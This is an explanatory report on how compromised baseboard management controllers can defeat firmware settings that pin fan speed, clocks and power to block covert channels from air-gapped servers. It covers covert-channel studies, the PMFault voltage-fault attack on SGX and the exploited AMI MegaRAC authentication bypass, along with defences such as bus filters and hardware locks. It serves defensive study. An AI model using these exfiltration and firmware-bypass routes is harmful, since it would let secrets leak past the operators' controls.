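# Compromised baseboard management controllers and the firmware settings that limit fan, clock and power signals

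## How server firmware holds fan, clock and power settings

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board, with its own processor, memory, firmware and network link. Administrators use it remotely to read temperatures, switch the server on or off, install firmware, or reach the screen and keyboard after the operating system has crashed. The host is the server that the BMC manages, including its processors, accelerators and operating system. In most servers, the BMC also controls the fans, and it often has a path to the parts that set processor power and voltage.

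Organisations with valuable secrets sometimes keep a machine "air-gapped", with no link to outside networks. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft have reported protecting critical AI infrastructure this way. Malware on such a machine cannot send data out over a network, but it can use a covert channel, which carries data through something not meant to carry it. For example, it can vary the noise of a fan or the current in a power cable, which a nearby instrument can pick up. One defence is an emanation control, a setting that fixes, smooths or randomizes fan speed, clock frequency or power draw so that software cannot signal through it. This defence depends on the firmware that applies the setting, much of which runs on the BMC or takes commands from it.

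### What the controller connects to

A BMC shares a board with the host but has its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system (usually Linux) and user accounts, according to *Lights Out*, a 2026 survey of BMC flaws by the security researcher HD Moore. The BMC runs on an auxiliary power rail that is live whenever the server has mains power, so it starts before any host firmware runs and stops only when the mains power is cut, not when the host shuts down. This suits fan control, because the fans must run at suitable speeds while the host is starting and after it has crashed. Because the BMC has its own storage, reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing the host's disks leaves the BMC's firmware, configuration and accounts unchanged.

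In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) traced the wiring on one widely used board, the Supermicro X11SSL-CF. The BMC's firmware and the host's startup firmware (the BIOS) are stored in separate flash chips. Two Ethernet ports lead to the BMC, one for management only and one that it can share with the host. A slow two-wire bus links the BMC to the host processor and other devices, and by default to the voltage regulator that feeds the processor. Moore's survey lists more links on other boards: USB, over which the BMC presents a virtual keyboard and boot disks to the host; PCIe, the fast bus for graphics and network cards; and side channels into the processor package for reading temperatures and adjusting limits.

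The BMC receives commands mainly through two standards, IPMI and Redfish. IPMI, whose version 2.0 dates from 2004, assigns each command a minimum privilege level, the highest being Administrator. Redfish, the newer standard, is web-based. Administrators normally send both kinds of command over an out-of-band management network, which is supposed to be separate from the network the servers use for their work. Anyone who connects over the management network should have to log in.

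Host software can also send commands to the BMC from inside the server, through a link called the host interface, without using the network. Administrators can use this link to reset a lost BMC password, and host software can use it to pass on information that the BMC has no sensor for. On the board that Chen and Oswald studied, sending IPMI commands over this link requires root access, meaning full rights on the host's operating system, but no BMC password. Moore found the same in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware that Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and others build on. Because commands from the host belong to no login session, the firmware treats them all as coming from an Administrator, so they can create accounts, set passwords and install firmware. HPE's controllers offer similar access through Redfish.

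Operators can limit the host's access to the controller. OpenBMC has a filter that restricts host commands to an approved list, but operators must enable it, and Lenovo's controller lets them choose the host's privilege level. According to Moore, companies that rent out whole physical servers disable the standard host channel because it would give each customer a route into the controller. An emanation control calls for the same caution because the software it is supposed to contain runs on the host.

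### From a stored value to a physical effect

Fan, processor, voltage and GPU settings live in different places, and the BMC does not enforce all of them itself.

| Setting | Where the value sits | What enforces it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | Configuration on the BMC's flash | A control program on the BMC | BMC administrators; any code with full rights on the BMC |
| Processor frequency or power limit | BIOS settings, copied into processor registers at startup | Power-management logic inside the processor | Host firmware; host root, unless the firmware locks the registers; the BMC on some boards |
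| Processor voltage over PMBus | Registers in the voltage regulator | The regulator | Any device that can send commands on the bus, often including the BMC |
| GPU clock or power limit | Firmware and registers on the GPU card | The GPU's own firmware | Host root through the driver; on some boards a management controller |

The fan path is the easiest to follow because OpenBMC publishes it. OpenBMC's *How to Configure Phosphor-pid-control* describes a program with a two-part configuration. One part lists the sensors and fans and where to read or write each value. The other divides the server into zones and assigns fan and temperature controllers to each. In the simplest arrangement, a controller holds a table of up to 20 temperatures, each paired with an output. The program takes the hottest reading, finds the highest temperature in the table that does not exceed it, and uses the paired output.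 A small dead band keeps the fan from switching back and forth between two steps when the temperature is near a boundary. If controllers request different speeds, the zone uses the highest, within configured limits.

A faster loop then drives the fan. About ten times a second, it compares the target speed with the fan's reported speed and corrects the electrical signal to the motor. The signal is a series of pulses, and their width determines how hard the fan turns.

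An operator can pin the fans at one speed by assigning the same output to every temperature. OpenBMC's *PID Control Tuning & Logging* also documents a tuning mode in which the program reads a single fixed speed from a file. Either way, the speed is an ordinary stored value, and anyone who can edit files on the BMC and restart the program can change it. Fans pinned below the failsafe speed can also speed up without any edit. When a sensor reading that the program depends on is missing for too long, the zone falls back to the failsafe speed, 75% in OpenBMC's example, or, by default, to the calculated speed if that is higher.

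An unpinned table gives the host considerable influence over the fans. According to the overview in OpenBMC's *phosphor-pid-control*, the program adjusts the fans using its own sensors and thermal data that the host sends over IPMI. Malware on the host could therefore change the fan speed without touching the configuration, either by working the processor harder or by reporting a false temperature. A flat table prevents both, since it sets the same fan speed at every temperature.

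The processor itself enforces limits on its frequency and power. It can run in several performance states, each a pairing of frequency and voltage, and a frequency limit rules out the states above a certain level. Under a power limit, the processor estimates its own power draw and slows down when the average exceeds the limit. The host's startup firmware usually writes both limits from BIOS settings. On many servers, the BMC can change BIOS settings, and Moore found BMC commands on AMD-based servers from six vendors that access these limits directly.

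The processor normally requests the voltage it needs over a private link to the regulator, which supplies it. Many server regulators also accept commands over PMBus, a standard bus that lets a controller read and configure voltage regulators and power supplies. On the Supermicro board, PMBus offers a mode in which the value set over the bus overrides the processor's request. Chen and Oswald used this mode to change the processor's voltage from the BMC.

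The GPU's firmware enforces its limits on the card, and the usual way to change them is through the driver on the host. The trade-press article *Security Researchers Turn Cooling Fans, Graphics Processing Units Into Data Exfiltration Vectors* describes a driver for AMD cards that lets host software set the clock in steps of 1 MHz, which researchers at the company Duo Security used to encode and send data. On NVIDIA's accelerator boards, a second controller, the HGX management controller, manages the GPUs and receives its commands through the BMC. A GPU limit can therefore depend on the host, the BMC, or both not being compromised.

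### Signalling through fans and power

The best-known fan experiment dates from 2016. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *Fansmitter*, ran malware on a Dell desktop computer with no speakers and put a Samsung phone in the same room as the receiver. The malware switched a fan between two speeds, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. A spinning fan emits a tone at the rate its blades pass a fixed point,

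f = nR / 60,

where f is in hertz, n is the number of blades and R the speed in revolutions per minute. A seven-blade fan at 1,000 revolutions per minute hums at about 117 Hz, and at 1,600 it hums at about 187 Hz, a difference that a phone's microphone can pick out. The fastest transmission ran at 15 bits a minute, or 900 bits an hour, with the phone one metre away. At four and eight metres the rate was 600 bits an hour. Those rates are useless for documents but enough for a password, and a 256-bit encryption key would take about 17 minutes at the higher one. The time a fan needs to speed up and slow down sets most of the limit.

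*SpiralSpy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaced the microphone used in earlier work with a small 24 GHz radar that read fan speed from reflections. It reached 2 bits a second per fan, or 6 with three fans at once, at up to eight metres. The malware changed the fan speed by about 1%, too little for a person to notice. *GPU-FAN* (2022) showed that the fans on graphics cards can also leak small amounts of data over several metres. Software on the host controlled both the desktop fans in the 2016 work and the computer fans in the radar study. In a server whose BMC drives the fans, the BMC sits between that software and the fans.

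A fan held at one speed cannot carry a signal, because 0 and 1 sound the same. Guri and colleagues listed fan regulation by software among their countermeasures but added that low-level malware could get around it, which is the argument for moving the control into firmware that the host cannot change. However, Li and colleagues point out that locking the fan controls causes constant noise or wastes power, presumably because a fixed speed has to be high enough for the hottest job the server will run.

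Power is harder to pin down. *SPECTER* (2026), a study of leaks through USB power, separates channels in which malware controls a peripheral directly from channels in which it varies the computer's workload. Fan control belongs to the former group, most power signalling to the latter. The switching power of a chip is roughly

P = αCV²f,

where f is now the clock frequency, V the voltage, C the electrical capacitance of the circuits, and α the fraction of them that switch in each cycle. Firmware can fix V and f. The program that happens to be running determines α, and a program can change it at will.

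Two experiments have used this freedom to send data. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) used malware to vary the load on a processor and read the resulting signal from the mains wiring. They reached 1,000 bits a second on the line that fed the computer and 10 bits a second at the building's main electrical panel. Xiao and colleagues alternated arithmetic with memory access on a GPU and picked up the changing magnetic field with a sensor that costs about three dollars. They sent more than 133 bits a second, with errors in under 1.2% of bits, and the malware didn't need root privileges. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Bit2Watt*, mainly studied harm to the power grid, but they also showed that ordinary user code can swing a GPU's power draw up to 6,000 times a second.

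A locked clock would have stopped the Duo Security signal, but would not on its own have stopped any of the others. A plain power cap would not have stopped them either, because malware can still vary the power draw below the cap. A control on the workload channel has to even out the total draw, for example by burning power when the real work pauses. Ji and colleagues mention GPU power smoothing and rack-level energy storage, which Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA developed to protect the electricity supply from the swings of AI training. Smoothing that keeps a grid stable may not be fine enough to hide a deliberate signal in the kilohertz range.

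### Two conditions and three attackers

Even a well-chosen control works only if its setting is correct and the code enforcing it is the approved code, because approved code will still apply a bad setting and unapproved code may ignore a good one.

Suppose an operator has fixed a server's fan speed at 6,000 revolutions per minute, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) stores that setting. The host holds an encryption key, and someone has left a microphone in the room.

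Malware with root on the host cannot drive the fans directly, because their control wires run to the BMC, and with a flat fan table, heating the processor does not change their speed. If the operator has closed off the BMC from the host, the pin holds and the malware has to fall back on varying the workload. If the host interface is open, the malware can make itself an administrator on the BMC and change the setting by any route the firmware offers, including installing different firmware. Some hardware also has a lower-level opening. Moore notes that two generations of ASPEED BMC chips shipped with bridges that let root on the host read and write all of the controller's memory. Firmware can switch the bridges off, but affected machines stayed on sale for years after the flaw became public in 2019. Both routes require only root on the host, which the pin was meant to withstand.

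Someone on the management network can reach the BMC's login page but not the key, and needs a password or a flaw in the login to get further. Once logged in, they control the host's keyboard, boot disks and power switch, as well as the firmware updater, so they can reach both the key and the fans. The fan channel is less useful to this attacker because they can often send the data out over a network. It is more useful where the management network is cut off from the outside and an insider there unpins the fans for malware that arrived some other way. If the attacker has changed only the setting, the approved code is still running, and an operator who reads the table back will see the new value.

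Reading back the stored fan setting does not help if an attacker has replaced the BMC firmware. The altered firmware can leave the value at 6,000, and report 6,000, while varying the pulses it sends to the fans. Compromised BMC firmware has given false reports in at least one real case: iLOBleed, an implant that investigators found in HPE controllers in 2021, pretended to carry out firmware upgrades while staying in place. The attacker may not need malware on the host to get the key. On HPE's iLO 4 controller, researchers have read host memory from the BMC through a 16-megabyte window, leaving no sign visible to the host's operating system. Each of these abilities has been demonstrated or found in use, but no published experiment combines a BMC compromise with an emanation channel, whether through fans, clocks or power draw.

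Server makers have three main protections against replaced or outdated firmware. Signed firmware carries a digital signature that the device should check before installing or running it. This check must start from a root of trust, which is hardware or fixed code that the device accepts without a check. Rollback protection blocks older versions that have a valid signature but known flaws. Remote attestation lets a distant verifier check the device's state. The device signs measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of its code or configuration, and the verifier compares them with the reference values for an approved state. A measurement of the firmware alone can be used to check the code that drives the fans, but not whether the table still holds 6,000.

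## PMFault: a compromised controller changes a processor's voltage

PMFault is Chen and Oswald's name for a pair of attacks in which a server's BMC changes the host processor's voltage, regardless of what the processor has requested. It is the closest published demonstration that a compromised BMC can override a power setting the rest of the machine depends on.

Chen and Oswald's main test machine was a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor and an ASPEED AST2400 as its BMC. They assumed an attacker with root on the host but no BMC password and no physical access. Such an attacker could be ransomware that has taken over the operating system or a customer who rents a whole physical server. Chen and Oswald soldered wires to the board while working out how it behaved, but the finished attacks ran entirely from software.

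### How the commands reached the regulator

The BMC's firmware had no digital signature. Update packages carried a checksum to detect accidental damage, but anyone can recalculate a checksum after changing a package. The packages also had some encryption, but the key was in the firmware. Chen and Oswald built altered firmware that gave them root access to the BMC, and the BMC's updater installed it. The updater also accepted packages over the host interface, so the attack needed no BMC password.

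Once the PMFault researchers controlled the BMC, they could command the voltage regulator. A pair of jumpers, small removable connectors on the board, could have disconnected the BMC from the regulator, but Supermicro shipped the board with the jumpers set to connect the two and didn't mention the jumpers in the user manual or the quick reference guide.

An attacker with root on the host could command the voltage regulator without replacing the BMC's firmware, because the BMC's IPMI service included a function that relays raw messages to devices on the controller's internal buses. Firmware checks would not detect this attack, since the BMC runs its approved code throughout. An insider on the management network with valid BMC credentials could use the same function or install altered firmware through the BMC's web page.

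The host processor shares a bus with the regulator on this board, and Chen and Oswald tried using root access on the host to change the voltage without the BMC. The processor halted as soon as the regulator switched to the new voltage, so software running on it could not switch the voltage back. They then connected a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, to the bus. The processor recovered once the Pi restored the normal settings, provided the voltage had not fallen too far. The attack therefore needed a second computer, such as the BMC, that keeps running while the processor is halted.

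### Faults in an enclave and two destroyed processors

The first attack targeted Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that runs code in a protected area called an enclave. Even root on the host is not supposed to be able to read or alter an enclave. Enclaves are meant to let people process secrets on machines they do not control, such as a cloud provider's.

A processor whose voltage is slightly too low may keep running but get some results wrong, because its circuits no longer settle within a clock cycle. Chen and Oswald had the BMC lower the voltage gradually while the host repeated a multiplication, until wrong answers appeared. They then did the same while an enclave computed RSA signatures. Signing code often saves time by calculating separately with each of the key's two secret primes and combining the results. If a fault spoils only one of these calculations,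 the signature is still correct with respect to the other prime, and a short calculation with the public key reveals that prime and hence the private key.

The researchers ran 253 automated tests in about nine hours. Faults occurred in 194 of them, and in 66 (26% of all tests) the faulty result was enough to recover the private key. On average, it took less than nine minutes to get a usable fault. The attack was conspicuous, however, because the server could crash when the voltage fell too far, and the test rig then had to restart it through the power button.

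The second attack raised the voltage. Intel specifies a range of 0.55 to 1.52 V for this processor, but the regulator could supply up to about 3 V, and commands on the bus could turn off its over-current protection. Chen and Oswald drove the supply to 2.84 V for about a millisecond. After they raised it beyond the rated range twice, the processor permanently stopped working. They destroyed a second, identical processor in the same way and then stopped, for environmental and financial reasons. Two other Supermicro boards of the same generation crashed when Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage. The researchers did not try to damage those machines because a third party had provided them for remote testing.

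Neither attack sent data through an emanation channel. Chen and Oswald did not look for a signal in the server's noise, magnetic field or mains current, and had no emanation control to defeat. The experiment shows that a BMC can control the processor's voltage. Switching power varies with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 5% cuts that power by about 10% if the clock and workload are unchanged. In principle, a BMC could therefore vary a server's power draw even while the host did steady work. Nobody has published measurements of how much of that variation would remain after the power supply smoothed it, or of how fast the voltage changes could be before the processor could no longer tolerate them.

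### Why Intel's earlier fix did not help

Several groups had already published attacks in 2019 that lowered the voltage of SGX processors from software, using a voltage control built into the processor. The best known is Plundervolt. According to Intel (2019), the flaw mattered only on machines with SGX switched on. Intel's list of affected products includes the Xeon E3 v6 family, which Chen and Oswald later used. Intel's fix, which server makers distributed in BIOS updates, disabled the voltage control. Intel also updated SGX's attestation, in a process it calls TCB recovery, so that a remote party could confirm that the control was off before trusting an enclave with a secret.

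In PMFault, the BMC bypasses that control by sending commands directly to the regulator over PMBus, which the fix did not block. An attestation report from a server under attack would still correctly show that the processor's own control is disabled.

Chen and Oswald point out that SGX attestation cannot establish whether the regulator has a PMBus connection, whether another microcontroller on the board can use it, or what firmware that microcontroller runs. SGX does not measure the BMC's firmware, which is in a separate flash chip, or the position of a jumper. PCIe cards may be a further gap. If another jumper on this board, off by default, is turned on, it connects the cards to the same bus, and a card with compromised firmware could send the regulator the same commands.

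A customer could therefore successfully verify an enclave and then send a private key to a server whose BMC could extract it. An auditor trying to confirm an emanation control remotely would have the same problem, because this kind of attestation covers the processor but not the voltage regulator or the fans.

### What the manufacturers replied

Chen and Oswald reported the problem to Intel and Supermicro in April 2022. Intel examined its own server boards and found them unaffected, but did not comment on what the attack meant for SGX. Four years earlier, Intel (2018) had disclosed a flaw of this class in the BMC firmware of its server products. The flaw could let an attacker with administrative privileges read and write without authorization on SMBus, the general two-wire bus to which Supermicro's board also connected its regulator.

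Supermicro acknowledged the problem and said that the attacks do not work on its 12th-generation boards, which filter PMBus commands and have secure boot and signed updates for the BMC. It supplied one of these boards, the X12DPi-NT6, for testing. Chen and Oswald found that the updater verified a signature, that the BMC no longer relayed raw messages to the regulator, and that the host processor had no connection to the regulator's bus. They concluded that the board was not directly vulnerable but warned that the update process might still have unknown flaws.

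However, this filter runs on the BMC, so an attacker who has replaced the BMC's firmware can leave it out. The filter stops host software from commanding the regulator through a BMC that runs approved firmware. Against an attacker who tries to replace that firmware, the protection depends on the signature check, and Supermicro's checks later needed three rounds of repair.

Supermicro's public advisory, *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023), is harder to reconcile with the company's reply because it lists the 12th-generation X12 and H12 lines as affected, along with X11 and H11. Chen and Oswald tested only one X12 board, so their result does not establish whether the rest of the line is affected. The remedy for all four lines was new signed BMC firmware. Once it is installed on an X11 or H11 board, the owner cannot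 go back to unsigned firmware.

Supermicro rated the flaw's severity as High, but Tenable's *CVE-2022-43309* (2023) gives its entry in the public register of vulnerabilities a score of 5.5 out of 10, or medium. The inputs to that score record no effect on confidentiality or availability, although Chen and Oswald had recovered private keys and destroyed two processors. An operator who ranks repairs by score would probably fix this one late. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the flaw, according to GCVE's *CVE-2022-43309* (2023).

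### Limits that BMC firmware cannot rewrite

Chen and Oswald do not think signed firmware is enough to prevent the overvolting attack, because another flaw might give an attacker access to the bus. In the long term, they recommend a regulator with a maximum voltage fixed in hardware. This would have saved the two processors but not protected the enclave, where the faults came from too low a voltage. Like a plain power cap, it would also leave room for a signal below the maximum, so for an emanation control the hardware has to fix the value itself, not just its maximum.

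Many regulators have a write-protect setting, but an attacker on the bus can often turn it off. Texas Instruments' *TPS544B27W* (2025), the datasheet of a regulator with a PMBus connection, describes the standard setting as a guard against accidental changes and explicitly not against malicious ones. The regulator on the Supermicro board could require a 16-bit passcode, but an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities.

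The Texas Instruments regulator also has a stronger mode, which blocks every write until the next power cycle. A trusted component must then turn the mode on again before an attacker reaches the bus. A BMC controls the server's power, so on some boards it might be able to clear the lock by power-cycling the regulator.

A physical pin avoids that problem. Texas Instruments' *TPS1689* (2025) describes a chip that protects the power path in servers and has a pin for blocking PMBus writes. Connecting the pin to ground blocks writes and overrides the chip's software setting. Neither firmware nor a remote administrator can undo a soldered connection, so if the locked value turns out to be wrong, someone has to modify the board.

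Blocking all writes to a regulator has a drawback, because operators use these commands for maintenance. For example, OpenBMC's *Voltage Regulator Update Daemon* lets the BMC install new firmware on regulators over the same bus, which would not work if the regulators blocked all writes. In November 2025, OpenBMC (2025) extended the program to more regulators from Monolithic Power Systems, which also made the regulator on Chen and Oswald's board.

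Disconnecting the bus has a greater drawback, because the BMC then also loses its readings from the regulator. Remote access to the regulator can also matter for recovery, as Chen and Oswald's test of an ASRock board shows. They could not set the board's voltage precisely, but with root on the host they could switch the regulator off. Commands to the regulator worked from the host but not remotely through the BMC, so an administrator could not reverse the change over the network. An ordinary remote restart left the server in an endless boot loop, and someone had to go to the machine and cut its power.

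A filter in a separate chip preserves more of the management functions. Chen and Oswald suggest a small microcontroller that listens to the bus and jams a forbidden command before it finishes. Lattice Semiconductor's *Lattice Sentry I2C Filter IP Core* describes a commercial design that sits between a controller and the devices it commands. It lets all reads through but blocks any write not on an approved list. ASPEED's AST1060, a root-of-trust chip for server boards, also includes a bus filter, according to Lin's *Update Aspeed MiniBMC section to include AST1060 PFR processor* (2025). With such a filter, a BMC could still read temperatures and voltages but could not change the voltage, as long as it could not edit the approved list.

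The list has to be updated to match the hardware and the BMC firmware. Intel (2024) describes changes to the filter in the release notes for the protection chip on one of its server boards. In July 2022, Intel changed an address in the filter's rules, after which the rules matched only BMC firmware from a particular version onward. Two months later, it had to add a component to the approved list. In May 2023, it changed the filter to reset whenever the BMC resets and to restart itself if it hangs for more than three seconds. An operator with several server models would need to keep a correct list for each one.

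The protection chip can also have flaws. *LeaPFRogging PFR Implementations* (NCC Group, 2023) describes a review of Tektagon, root-of-trust firmware that AMI had released as open source. The reviewer found two memory-safety errors in an afternoon. One was in the code that handles commands from the BMC, so a compromised BMC might have been able to take over the chip meant to protect the server from it. AMI needed several rounds of repairs, and NCC Group confirmed only in August 2023, ten months after its first report, that the last of the affected code was no longer in use.

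A bus filter does not protect the fans if the BMC generates their control pulses itself, as it usually does with OpenBMC. A separate fan controller could generate them instead. Analog Devices' *MAX31760 Precision Fan-Speed Controller with Nonvolatile Lookup Table* describes a chip that stores its own table of temperatures and fan speeds and retains it when the power is off. A filter or a lock in the chip would still have to stop the BMC from changing the table. Analog Devices' *ADT7476 Datasheet* describes such a lock for another fan controller, intended to protect critical settings from rogue programs and viruses. If the table gave the same speed at every temperature and the BMC could not clear the lock, the fans would hold that speed whatever firmware the BMC was running. However, the operator could no longer speed them up remotely for a hotter workload or a failing neighbour.

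A cruder option is to run the fans at full speed all the time. The Analog Devices ADT7470 fan controller has an input that forces the fans to full speed, intended for startup and extreme heat. If no command on the bus can override that input, a designer could wire it permanently on. The fans would then carry no signal and the server would not overheat from lack of airflow, but fan noise and power use would always be at their maximum.

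These board-level measures do not solve the problem for a remote customer, who cannot use SGX attestation to check that a pin is grounded or a filter is present. Chen and Oswald therefore want the long-term defence inside the processor package. The processor could monitor its supply voltage, as Intel has begun to do for critical parts of its systems, or it could contain the whole regulator. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of attacks that use power-management features, discusses making regulators less precise instead. Coarser voltage steps and slower changes would make it harder for an attacker to cause a fault at a chosen moment, and slower changes should also limit how fast a BMC could signal through the voltage. According to the survey, nobody has studied how well this would work against faults. Less precise regulators would also waste energy, and manufacturers are moving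 towards regulators that change voltage faster and more precisely.

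## AMI MegaRAC: an authentication flaw exploited in real attacks

CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware, allowed anyone who could reach the controller's Redfish service to become an administrator. The attacker didn't need root on the host or a password for the BMC. PMFault, which targeted a different make of firmware, required one or the other. In June 2025, CVE-2024-54085 became the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

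MegaRAC SPx is BMC firmware that AMI (American Megatrends) writes and supplies to server makers, which adapt it to their own boards. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that AMI's BMC firmware is in millions of devices and that NVIDIA is among the makers that use it.

### What the flaw allowed

The firmware security company Eclypsium found the flaw while checking AMI's patch for a similar one from 2023. According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, the patch had fixed the original problem, but a new way to bypass the login had appeared. The company could not yet say whether an incomplete patch or a change elsewhere in the code had caused it.

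The flaw is an authentication bypass by spoofing. MegaRAC can accept Redfish commands from the server's own host, over the host interface, without a login. It checked the origin of requests poorly, so a network request could pass as one from the host. Eclypsium used this to create an administrator account on an HPE Cray XD670, which gave access to the web login and every remote function of the BMC. The XD670 is a server for AI and high-performance computing, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*.

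Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in three firmware versions for the XD670, two on physical hardware and the third, the newest at the time, in an emulator. It tested an Asus server's firmware only in an emulator, and for an ASRock Rack device it only read the code. It expected more products to be affected because over a dozen manufacturers build on AMI's firmware.

Software on the host could also exploit the flaw through the internal Redfish link, so isolating the management network would not have blocked this attack.

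AMI gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Eclypsium calculated 9.4 for a BMC that an attacker can reach only from another machine on the same network, so isolating the BMC this way hardly lowers the score. *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists MegaRAC SPx version 12 before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5 as affected.

### What is known about the attacks

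AMI disclosed the flaw on 11 March 2025 and released a fix to its customers, the server makers. Eclypsium knew of no attacks at that point, but it warned that writing an exploit would not be hard for anyone who located the flaw, because AMI's firmware images are not encrypted.

On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, citing "evidence of active exploitation". The announcement did not describe that evidence or name an attacker or a victim. In CVE Program's *CVE-2024-54085*, CISA also assesses that attackers can automate the exploit and use it to gain total control of the target. The catalogue data in GCVE (2025) list the flaw's use in ransomware as unknown, and an entry from June 2026 still lists its use in malware as unknown.

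It is therefore unclear which makers' servers the attackers entered, how many, and what they did once inside. No public account of the attacks mentions a changed fan, clock or power setting. Eclypsium, which sells tools for finding flaws like this one, argues in *A Historic First* that AI data centres are an attractive target for state-backed groups. This seems plausible, but Eclypsium cites no case.

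This was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, but according to Moore, attackers were already using BMC flaws to gain access in 2017 and 2018, including in a ransomware campaign called JungleSec. The change in 2025 was that a government agency confirmed an attack on a current product and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to apply the makers' fixes or, where no fix or workaround existed, stop using the product.

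### From AMI's fix to a repaired server

An operator cannot install AMI's corrected code directly. Each server maker first has to merge it into its own version of the firmware, test the result on its own boards and publish an image for each product line. Some customers wait longer because their supplier also tests the update. Thomas-Krenn, a German company that builds servers from other makers' parts, does this before offering updates, according to Fischer in *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085*. Customers who need an update sooner can get it from the board maker. The operator then has to install the image on every node, which Eclypsium notes means downtime.

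HPE was among the quickest makers to patch the flaw. A notice from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) dates HPE's critical update for the Cray XD670 to 11 March, the day AMI published the flaw, though TechRadar's *Asus patches security flaw which could have bricked servers* dates HPE's bulletin to 20 March. Six weeks after AMI's release, Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025) described makers' patches as "slowly trickling out". Lenovo's patch came on 17 April, according to a passage from that article that the user itwbennett quoted on Slashdot in *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*. Asus's updates for four motherboards were dated 12 to 28 March but seem to have appeared only in late April.

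Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) followed on 25 April and lists a different fixed version for each of four board families. Three of these version numbers begin with 12 and one with 13, like AMI's own, but HPE's fixed version for the XD670 is 1.19 and one of Asus's is 2.1.28. An operator with a mixed fleet can't tell from AMI's advisory whether a given node is safe, and needs a list of fixed versions for each maker and board.

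The best-documented delay is at the storage company NetApp, whose appliances contain servers with AMI's firmware. NetApp (2025) opened its advisory on 28 March and took until 23 April to determine which of its products had the flaw. On 15 May it announced that it would not fix five older server models. It released its fix for the StorageGRID appliances on 30 July, 141 days after AMI's and two weeks after the federal deadline. Until then, NetApp advised owners of those appliances to unplug the BMC's network port or put it behind a firewall. Unplugging the port keeps remote attackers out, but it also prevents remote management and leaves the host's internal link to the BMC open.

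Delays can be much longer than this. In January 2025, Cybersecurity Help's bulletin *Multiple vulnerabilities in HPE Cloudline CL4150 Gen10 Server* covered a MegaRAC flaw that Eclypsium had disclosed in December 2022. Even new machines almost always arrive with old firmware, according to Eclypsium. Large operators can at least press their suppliers. When Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of data centres, dealt with earlier BMC flaws, it asked the manufacturer Quanta to confirm that its firmware was safe. Some versions were not, and Cloudflare then tested a patch and deployed it across the affected machines.

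Nobody appears to have published a count of the systems still open to CVE-2024-54085 in 2026. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) found 4,110 devices on the public internet that seemed to run MegaRAC, but the company could not read their firmware versions, so the unpatched share was unknown. The nearest figures from 2026 cover many flaws and makers. Moore found that known flaws left 2.0% of the management devices he scanned on the internet, and 8.3% of those in a sample of internal networks, open to an attacker with no password. These figures don't show how many owners of MegaRAC servers installed this fix, but they suggest that devices on internal networks are no better maintained than those on the internet.

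A scanner can find unpatched nodes only if it has a check for the flaw. Tenable's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Authentication Bypass by Spoofing Vulnerability (CVE-2024-54085)* listed one check as still in development on 22 July 2026, sixteen months after AMI published the flaw. Other tools may have had a check earlier.

### NVIDIA's study of the same firmware

More evidence about MegaRAC comes from NVIDIA's offensive security team. Its post *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package common in modern data centres, and nine working exploits. The post names AMI as the firmware's vendor.

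The post describes research from 2023 or earlier. Because it appeared around June 2025, when Pinkston (2025) reported on it in *Enhancing Data Center Security*, its findings can look like new flaws on top of CVE-2024-54085. DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023), the abstract of a talk on 12 August 2023, describes the same research and reports that the team found the bugs in AMI MegaRAC while analysing NVIDIA hardware. AMI has since patched them and coordinated fixes with its customers. The study is therefore evidence about how the firmware was built in 2023, not about how many vulnerabilities a fully updated server has now.

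The team had no source code and worked from a firmware image taken from a device. Differences in response time revealed which usernames existed, and a weakness in IPMI known since 2013 then let the team obtain data for guessing the password offline. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them. Another flaw let the team corrupt the controller's memory during a login attempt and run its own code there without logging in. This was not difficult, because the firmware lacked several defences long standard on ordinary computers, such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses.

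Code that an intruder runs in the controller's memory leaves the signed firmware image in flash unchanged, so a signature check at installation or startup does not detect it. The code can still do what altered firmware could do, at least until the controller restarts.

The team also gained access to the host through the BMC. It used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change how the host started and open a command line on the host's operating system without a host password. It used another function to write directly to the flash chip that holds the host's startup firmware and settings, and to switch off Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of the software that starts the host. NVIDIA says it tested and confirmed this.

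### Changing the settings with approved firmware

CVE-2024-54085 gives an attacker an ordinary administrator session, which is meant for changing settings, so the attacker does not need most of these flaws.

NVIDIA's post lists changing BIOS settings among the normal uses of the BMC's remote console. An intruder could therefore restart the server and remove a processor's frequency limit in the BIOS menus, unless the operator has set a BIOS password. The intruder could also use the console to get a command line on the host, as NVIDIA's team did, and then change GPU limits through the GPU's driver. On some AMD-based servers, the firmware accepts commands to change processor power limits even from users without administrator accounts.

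Fan control depends more on the maker. If the maker's firmware lets an administrator set a fixed speed or choose a cooling profile remotely, the intruder can do so too. Otherwise, the intruder would have to find another flaw or install different firmware. An administrator can also undo the precautions that keep the host away from the controller. If the operator has closed the host interface with a BMC setting, an intruder may be able to reopen it and use malware on the host to carry out the rest of the attack.

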